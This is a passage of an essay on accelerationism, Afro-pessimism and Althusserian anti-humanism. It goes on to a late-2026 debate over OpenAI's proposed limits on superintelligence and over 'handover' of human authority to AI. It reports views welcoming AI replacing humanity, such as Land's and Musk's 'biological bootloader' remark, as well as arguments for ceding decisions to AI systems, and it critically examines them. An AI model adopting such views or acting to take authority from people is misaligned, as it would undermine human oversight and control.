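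Land also had to abandon much of his earlier thinking before he could praise capitalism. In the apartheid essay he had called a complete surrender of social decisions to the market "an impossible megalomaniac fantasy". According to *A Marxist heresy?*, his circle at Warwick still claimed in the 1990s that going further into capitalism would produce something "capitalism could no longer control". Land later gave up even that hope and wrote that capitalism has "no external limit". Žižek argues in Compact that this is where Land breaks with Deleuze and Guattari, since Land allows no way of loosening social codes except capital's own.

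In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), Deleuze and Guattari warned against dismantling social and bodily structures too suddenly, and they saw a suicidal impulse in Nazism. Land dropped this caution, which he thought cowardly. He also rejected their account of Nazism, because he believed the Nazis had wanted too much order. He no longer treated the victims of capitalism as a special case. He saw every cell and planet as a prisoner of its own structure, so in his view a black miner in Johannesburg had no particular grievance.

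The last step does not follow even from Land's own premises. Mackay and Brassier ask why only capitalism should be able to set things free if the whole cosmos is locked into structures. Land's motive may therefore have been consistent without his conclusions being inevitable. Marx took much of his theory of value from Ricardo, but people do not group him with capitalists for that reason.

### Form

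Noys's 2025 essay "The Corpse of Accelerationism", the preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*, gives a different reason for grouping some of these writers. Noys recalls the 2010s as a brief age of manifestos, whose writers had lost patience with almost everything written before them. Left accelerationists dismissed existing left politics as "folk politics". Speculative realists complained that earlier philosophers had studied only how people relate to the world, not the world itself. The communizers, a current on the far left, accused the left of writing programmes for workers when the identity of "worker" was dissolving. Noys's "more recent example" is the Afro-pessimist attack on earlier radicals for ignoring how slavery structures society and thought.

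Noys finds this ironic because the new movements were repeating an old pattern. Heidegger had dismissed most of Western philosophy as metaphysics and called Nietzsche the last metaphysician. Derrida could then imply that Heidegger had fallen into metaphysics himself.

Noys mentions Afro-pessimists in one sentence of the essay. He does not call them accelerationists or nihilists, or say that their charge against earlier radicals is false. They would not meet his definition of accelerationism either, since they show no wish to embrace technology.

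His remark could still support a more serious objection. People who believe that everyone before them made the same mistake can easily treat disagreement as another instance of it. Wilderson writes that a Black radical agenda is "terrifying to most people on the Left", so a leftist who rejects his theory may seem merely frightened. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), accuses Land of being similarly immune to reasons. Marxists, too, have often dismissed critics as bourgeois.

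This is a real fault, and students who learn an argument in order to win rounds may be especially prone to it. But it is too common to show that these positions belong together. Descartes, for example, set out to doubt everything he had been taught. The habit also varies widely within each camp. Fermin, in *A Stethoscope to the World*, defends Wilderson's criticism of Marx, yet he says he is not trying to expose a fatal flaw in Marxism and calls it "invaluable".

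### Three attacks on "the human"

The most tempting reason to group Land, Wilderson and the French communist philosopher Louis Althusser is that all three attack the idea of the human, but they make at least three separate claims about it. One is that people built the category by excluding others from it, another is that the category explains very little about history, and a third is that something else may replace the species.

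Wilderson makes the claim about exclusion. AAIHS's *Blackness, Pessimism, and the Human* explains his disagreement with humanists, who assume that "rights, respect, and compassion" can eventually overcome any kind of suffering. Wilderson illustrates this disagreement by comparing two poems. Simon Ortiz's *From Sand Creek* is about American troops' 1864 massacre of Cheyenne and Arapaho people. Ortiz's victims have children, land and a future that the killers take from them, so a reader recognises them as wronged human beings. Wilderson's own poem is about Oscar Grant, a Black man whom a transit policeman shot dead in Oakland on New Year's Day 2009. In it, someone breaks the news to the bullet's widow. The bullet also has a name and friends in the streets, and the district attorney is already on the case.

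The satire is effective, but Wilderson wrote one of the two poems himself, so he partly created the contrast. The aftermath of the shooting is more ambiguous. Crowds protested in Oakland, and a jury convicted the officer of involuntary manslaughter, though he spent less than a year in jail.

Fermin makes the claim more precise. In his view, a worker and an employer are in conflict, but each recognises the other as someone who can bargain, whereas a master does not recognise a slave in this way. One of his examples comes from *Capital*. When the Factory Acts limited children's hours and mills needed two sets of children a day, parents refused to sell the "half-timers" more cheaply than full-timers. The example is awkward because the children, unlike their parents, could not bargain. Marx wrote that a workman who sold his wife's and children's labour had become a slave-dealer.

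Althusser's "theoretical anti-humanism" is a claim about how to explain history. After Khrushchev denounced Stalin's "cult of personality" in 1956, Soviet officials adopted the slogan "All for Man", and many Marxists returned to Marx's early writings on human nature. Viewpoint Magazine's *Underground Currents* says that Althusser thought it a disaster for this necessary criticism of Stalinism to come from the right. In *Marxism and Humanism* (1964), Althusser replied that Marx had abandoned the philosophy of man in 1845. Marx had at first described history as people losing their essence to money, religion and the state and eventually taking it back, but he later explained history by the forces and relations of production.

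Althusser calls his anti-humanism "theoretical" because it concerns how to explain society. An engineer may explain a traffic jam by the number of cars and the width of the road, without mentioning the drivers' characters, and still want every driver to get home. Althusser likewise says that revolutionary struggle has always aimed to end exploitation and so to liberate people. He calls humanism an ideology, by which he means a set of images and ideas through which people live their relation to the world. In this sense an ideology is not just a lie, and even a communist society would need one. He thinks Marxists may sometimes have good reason to support humanism in politics.

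Althusser's example is a good one, because blaming Stalin's terror on a "cult of personality" describes how one man behaved without explaining how his psychology could have such consequences. But Althusser also writes that the socialist economy had developed "without essential damage" during those years, which included a famine that killed millions. It seems fair to suspect that his theory made this easier to write because it leaves so little room for individual people.

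Althusser and Wilderson come close to contradicting each other. Wilderson thinks the division between the Human and the Black underlies the whole modern world, so for him it explains almost everything. Althusser quotes Marx's remark that the "inhuman" is as much a product of present conditions as the "human". He would therefore ask which conditions produced the division, but Wilderson objects to Marxists who trace it back to the economy.

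Only Land and the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) look forward calmly to the replacement of humanity. Many people who fear advanced AI also think it could replace us, but Land differs from them in seeing no reason to resist.

Theorists can reject the category of "the human" without wishing harm on anyone inside or outside it. The word "gentleman" excluded most men for centuries, and the people who attacked that distinction did not want machines to replace gentlemen. A critic could try to connect the three claims by arguing that once theorists have discredited "the human", nobody has any grounds left for objecting to its disappearance. But Wilderson's complaint would make no sense unless Black people's suffering mattered, and that is a reason to object to anything that would kill them, including a superior intelligence.

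Negarestani identifies a likeness that is harder to dismiss. He argues that humanists revere the human and anti-humanists attack it, but both treat it as a finished object. He prefers to see humans as able to revise what they are. His criticism applies to Land, and probably to Wilderson, who writes that "Blackness cannot exist as other than Slaveness." It applies less to Althusser, who thinks people must keep changing as their conditions change.

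### Effect on readers

A critic might accept all these replies and still worry about how the books affect their readers. One reader might decide to wait for the revolution, another might conclude that no remedy exists, and a third that nobody is in control. If all three stop voting, the effect on a close election is the same whichever books they read.

Psychologists have found some support for the general mechanism. A 2023 review, *Social movements and collective behavior*, reports that believing collective action will work is one of the main predictors of taking part in it. Wilderson writes that Black suffering has "no imaginable strategy for redress", and Land argues that politics cannot change the outcome. On this theory, anyone who believes either of them should become less active. The prediction is much weaker for Marxists, because Marx and Luxemburg both told workers that strikes and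 campaigns for shorter hours were worth the effort.

The closest evidence on young people suggests the opposite. In *When opportunity structures matter for unfolding the sociopolitical development of adolescents*, Pinedo and Kruger (2025) surveyed 427 Americans aged 13 to 24 in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. They asked, for example, whether some racial groups and poor people have fewer chances to get ahead. Those who agreed more strongly had been more active over the previous year in protests, political clubs, contacting officials and similar activities. *Predicting Contribution in High Achieving Black and Latinx Youth* (2021) cites an earlier national study in which Latino youth who thought more critically about inequality were more likely to expect to vote.

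These results are reassuring about teaching students that society is unfair, but they do not test the belief that it is beyond repair. A student can agree that poor people have fewer chances and still trust the next government to do something about it. Pinedo and Kruger measured students' confidence in skills such as running a meeting or writing to a newspaper, but not whether students expected anyone in power to respond. They also surveyed the students only once, so activism may have shaped the students' opinions instead of the other way round.

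Pinedo and Kruger also cite two studies that followed students over time, one of which gives the critic some support. Rural students taking ethnic studies became more aware of inequality, but their motivation to act on it fell and their activity did not change. In the other study, urban students with several organisations to join became both more aware and more active. The researchers suspect that the rural students lost motivation because they had nowhere to act. If so, a youth group might have helped them more than changing what they read. The rural study is also weak evidence about Afro-pessimism, which is very different from ethnic studies.

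Critics fear radical action as well as apathy. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (2026) outlines a theory that people turn to radical action when they feel powerless within the system and so have nothing to lose. Uysal, Drury and Acar (2025), in *‘Nothing to lose or a world to win’*, tested this idea on 3,833 people in Germany, Turkey and the United Kingdom, 3,415 of them from a single German survey. People inclined towards confrontational protest tended to think it was legitimate and effective. Doubts about petitions and authorised marches did not explain this inclination, and low trust in politics did not directly explain it either. But people with low trust were more likely to see violence at protests as legitimate, so low trust may still play some part.

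These are also correlations, but they make it harder to argue that one theory causes both apathy and destruction, since a reader who has concluded that nothing works has little reason to destroy anything.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning 2,000 first-year students to seminars on Wilderson or on Frederick Douglass, then checking public voting records after the next election. If 60 per cent of the Douglass group and 55 per cent of the Wilderson group voted, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance alone. With only 100 students in each seminar, the same gap could easily be due to chance. A third seminar, on Luxemburg, would show whether the theories differ in their effects, and a follow-up survey could identify students who had stopped voting but joined a union.

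Even if these theories clearly lowered turnout, that would not make them one position, because an accurate lesson on how rarely a single vote decides an election might lower it too.

Negarestani describes another way readers might connect these positions. He thinks that an exhausted left, which has given up organising but still wants to feel radical, can mistake Land for a more daring kind of critique. He gives no figures for how often this happens, though it is easy to imagine a disappointed student moving from left-wing critique to Land. She would have changed her mind, perhaps without noticing, about whether anyone's suffering counts against capitalism.

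### The likenesses that survive

Some of the likenesses are real, but they connect different writers on different points.

| | Land's later work | Wilderson | Marx, as Althusser reads him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a particular order produce "the human"? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can people end that order by a strategy he describes? | No | No | Yes |
| Does suffering count against the order? | No | Yes | Yes |
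| Should capitalism go further? | Yes | No | Only as a way to end it |

The first row would justify teaching all three in a course on critics of humanism. The second gives some basis for the worry about despair, but only for Land and Wilderson, not Marx. Wilderson agrees with Marx and disagrees with Land on whether suffering matters, which is probably the most important question for anyone worried about nihilism. The label "accelerationist" concerns only the last row, where Wilderson and Land give opposite answers.

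## What the confusion does to debate about technology

Writers who agree that "the human" is a product of history can still disagree about who should control a machine, and that disagreement becomes practical when somebody proposes a limit. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as "the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on it. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that people were already arguing about such limits in October at The Curve, a conference of laboratory executives, officials and nonprofit leaders.

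In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) sets out the two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory must show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman want everyone to follow the same rules because otherwise cautious laboratories fall behind. They write that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since having to prove safeguards could delay a laboratory for years, but without an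 outside checker each laboratory would judge its own safeguards.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average the model did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely words. Most radical critics would start with who owns a model and what they use it for, which perplexity doesn't measure.

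### What a Marxist might reply

Marxists have written a good deal about AI, though we have to infer their reply to this proposal. Matteo Pasquinelli argues in *The Eye of the Master* (2023) that the designers of thinking machines have mostly copied the organisation of labour rather than the brain. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced mathematical tables by dividing the work among a few mathematicians, a small group who prepared the calculations, and dozens of people who only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage then designed an engine to replace the last group. Pasquinelli's history explains where the designs came from better than what the systems can now do.

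In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff consider whether general AI could let capitalism run with hardly any human workers. Land expects something close to this, but they see the prospect as a reason to fight capitalism. They also argue that left accelerationists are too hopeful about taking AI over. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) thinks the present technology is on track for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and expects "a new phase of class struggle". He complains that left-wing scepticism about AI has warped the judgement of many otherwise hard-headed people.

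A Marxist could support the limit without trusting the people who proposed it. In a footnote to *Capital*, Marx describes 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Wedgwood's, that petitioned in 1863 for a law limiting children's work. The owners said they deplored the evil but that competition ruled out "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Altman and Brockman have noticed the same difficulty, and Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. A Marxist would probably ask for the law first, then point out that a few companies could obey it and still own everything below the threshold. In *built for broad benefit*, OpenAI writes that it does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals", which offers an opening for immanent critique.

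### An Afro-pessimist reply, and Black studies that are not Afro-pessimist

Wilderson's reply also has to be inferred. He would probably begin with the phrase "humanity's control over its own future", because he thinks humanity defines itself by excluding Black people. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Even a kind owner can give a Labrador's puppies away, which is close to what Patterson meant by social death. Wilderson could say that the executives dread a condition their own society imposed on Black people for centuries and, in his view, still imposes.

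This is a good question for anyone who talks about "humanity" as if it had always controlled its future. It doesn't help much with the proposal, because an Afro-pessimist could support the threshold or ignore it, and the theory gives no basis for deciding where to set it.

Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, is not an Afro-pessimist, though she is sometimes grouped with Wilderson. In *Race After Technology* (2019), she uses "the New Jim Code" to describe technologies that reproduce old inequalities but seem more objective than the prejudice they replace. One example is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that the software used patients' predicted costs as a proxy for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave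 Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Benjamin, who wrote a commentary on the study for the same journal, would presumably tell Altman and Brockman that this kind of harm falls far below their threshold. The software was an ordinary statistical predictor, and its designers could repair it with an ordinary change, making it predict illness instead of cost. Benjamin also wants much larger changes, as her book's subtitle, "Abolitionist Tools", suggests, but one of the tools she discusses is an app that collected people's spare change to pay bail. Wilderson would expect repairs like these to leave the existing order intact.

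Ramon Amaro's *The Black Technical Object* (2022) is closer to Afro-pessimism. Drawing on Fanon, Amaro doubts that Black people gain much when engineers train a face-recognition system to recognize them better. He still looks for other ways of living with machine learning, so the label "Afro-pessimist" does not quite fit him either.

### Land's followers and e/acc

Land has said that every society tries to contain capitalism, and a follower would see the proposal as another attempt. The follower would probably reply that it will fail, because the first laboratory to cheat gains an advantage and the others cannot wait. Altman and Brockman's worry about falling behind supports this. But if their account of September is accurate, a leading company did stop for a while and suffered for it, which suggests that slowing down harms a company but is possible. A strict "unconditional" accelerationist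 would only forecast the failure and would have no reason to campaign for it.

Verdon, by contrast, does campaign, and has publicly opposed a pause in AI development. He is suspicious of safety rules that suit large companies, so he would probably call this a cartel. A start-up might ask why it should prove its safeguards by a standard that its biggest competitor proposed, using that competitor's preferred measurement.

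Even so, an accelerationist may vote for or against a limit. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the case for going slowly as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An accelerationist who thinks a disaster would lead to a long ban has a reason to be careful now.

### Answering the question about ownership

Confusing these positions lets people who own technology avoid an argument about ownership. In his manifesto, Andreessen describes the causes he lists as enemies as a campaign "against technology and against life", and traces it to "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism". This does not answer Pasquinelli or Villarreal, who do not oppose technology as such.

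Andreessen had done better four months earlier in "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), where he took up the Marxist claim that the owners of machines would end up with all the wealth. He replied that owners make the most money by selling to as many people as possible, as Tesla did when it started with an expensive sports car and worked towards a cheaper one. A Marxist can object that customers may get good cars while the owner's share of the gains keeps growing, and that people without wages cannot buy cars at any price. Both arguments are about who gains, and evidence could count against either.

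Some critics of ownership want to preserve an institution. In 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from removing its nonprofit parent's control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* relies on OpenAI's founding documents, which rule out "the private gain of any person", and on Altman's 2017 statement that OpenAI did not want to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders. That May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. Musk was suing over the same question, so the outcome can't be credited to the letter alone, but officials had at least treated the dispute as one about who controls the company.

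Other critics do want to dismantle some digital infrastructure. In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, Toscano (2026) writes about movements that try to "arrest and disassemble the infrastructure of digitalised domination", including data centres. A company can fairly call that hostile to its business, but it is very different from wanting society to collapse. The wish to stop data centres is also not confined to the far left. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

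### Accelerationists in Washington

Andreessen calls himself an accelerationist and has advised Trump. Anyone who learned the word from the quarrel over school debate, or from an FBI press release, would look for accelerationists among teenagers and neo-Nazis instead. Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that he had spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, since the election. He was there partly because of a grievance against Biden's officials, who he said had told him that the government would allow only a few large AI companies, which it would control, and that there was no point in funding start-ups.

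Trump made Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen's firm, his senior policy adviser on AI, and put David Sacks, another venture capitalist, in overall charge of AI policy. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, on his first day in office. In Paris the following month, Vice-President JD Vance said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that heavy regulation could kill a new industry, that established companies often ask for safety rules to protect themselves, and that AI would make American workers more productive.

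The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 added competition with China. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups. In March 2026 he appointed Andreessen to his council of science advisers.

These reasons deserve an answer on their merits, and some are strong. A start-up in Ohio, for example, would struggle to follow fifty different laws. But few of the reasons are distinctively accelerationist. Neither Vance nor the action plan appeals to the will of the universe or to Land's runaway loop, and a politician can want to beat China without wanting capital to escape human control. One self-described accelerationist and his business allies got much of what they wanted from officials who had their own reasons.

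They also lost in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives had passed. That August, backers including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman announced Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict state rules. Fifteen months later, Brockman was proposing limits on superintelligence. These positions can be consistent, since someone may want one demanding standard instead of fifty state ones, but voters have good reason to ask him which rules he would accept from a government.

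Newspapers have covered most of this thoroughly, but they tend not to connect the parts. The official labels rightly exclude Andreessen because he has not hurt anyone. But people who hear "accelerationism" only as a name for terrorism have no ready word for a lawful policy of developing technology as fast as possible.

### TESCREAL

Opponents of accelerationism lump people together as well. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist whose study with Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven movements under one acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings by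 technology, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The seven movements share members, funders and ideas.
2. They descend from twentieth-century eugenics, through transhumanism.
3. They share the goal of a utopia of enhanced or digital beings spread across space.
4. This goal drives the race to build AGI.
5. So engineers should stop chasing AGI and build systems with a definite purpose that someone can test.

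A lot of evidence supports the first claim. The same online forums, conferences and donors appear in the history of several leading laboratories. The final recommendation is sensible whether or not the history is right, because nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything.

The second claim is about where an idea came from, and that does not establish what its holders want now. In 2023, when Torres was already using the acronym TESCREAL, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that it ignores left-wing transhumanism. In 1929, for example, the Marxist physicist J. D. Bernal imagined rebuilt human bodies in space. Ozy Brennan's "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (Asterisk, 2024) objects that the acronym hides important disagreements among the groups.

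The largest disagreement is about whether to build superintelligence at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist, wants an international ban on it, while Andreessen lists existential risk among his enemies. Torres has replied that such people differ over the danger but want the same utopia, and treats e/acc as another variant of TESCREALism. They may well want the same distant future, but Yudkowsky would say that Altman and Brockman's proposal is far too weak, and Andreessen would probably want no limit. A legislator who knew only that both were "TESCREALists" could not predict either answer.

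Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, criticizes the beliefs themselves, which she calls cult-like. She describes AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". Some enthusiasts talk that way, but OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its performance at economically valuable work and doesn't mention sentience. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that such descriptions conflate: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. One could accept the first and doubt the third. Williams writes that dismissing all this as the talk of charlatans would be nice but wrong.

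*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) has a narrower target, the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep everyone safe. This criticism seems more useful because it applies to anyone who tells that story, regardless of which thinkers their ideas came from.

### Handing over what, and to whom?

A few days before the proposal, the industry had quarrelled in public about "handover". Mills reported in Axios on 25 November that some employees at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases. The reasoning is that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, more people die if humans insist on driving. Alexandr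 Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman defended human agency.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei complained Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, since they were building much the same products as he was. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

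Amodei's distinction is a good one, but two categories are too few.

| What people hand over | Example | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| A task | Driving a car | Yes, by taking the wheel |
| A class of decisions | Who receives a kidney, or how much income | Yes, while a law allows it and somebody still knows how |
| Final authority | What humanity does next | No |
| Understanding | A financial system nobody can follow | Perhaps not, and nobody chose to give it up |

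Most of the remarks Mills collected concern tasks or classes of decisions. The hardest to classify is from Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which describes a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". That goes well beyond completing a task, but he offered it as one possibility, and Mills also reports him saying that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. That inference is reasonable for the second row of the table, but much less so for the third.

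The last row describes a fear of the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which Castro reports. Harari expects a world in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science, rather than a coup.

People also confuse expecting a handover with wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will sideline people. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said this is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a laboratory employee who expects a benevolent AI to rule us all. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her. Connor Williams cites her estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support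 handover. She published it three weeks after moving to San Francisco, so it is an impression rather than a survey finding, and it could include people who, like the employee, are resigned to a handover but don't want one.

The employee agrees with Land that nobody can stop the process, but he wishes somebody could. Musk has sounded much closer to e/acc. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reports him tweeting that it would be a good fate for humanity to serve as a "biological bootloader", the small program that starts a larger one. Calling both men accelerationists would hide that only one of them is pleased. The employee still bears some responsibility, however, because his daily work brings the outcome he regrets a little closer.

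Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, calls OpenAI's post excellent but adds that rejecting handover is not a plan. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he writes that the only way he can see to avoid both a handover and something just as bad is not to build superintelligence. His argument is about final authority, and a limit on capability is at least the right kind of remedy for that. It would do little about the other rows. A system far below any capability limit could run a country's benefits office for so long that no official remembered how to work out a claim. A Marxist would also want to know which human was in control, since a system that did exactly what one chief executive told it would still be under human control.
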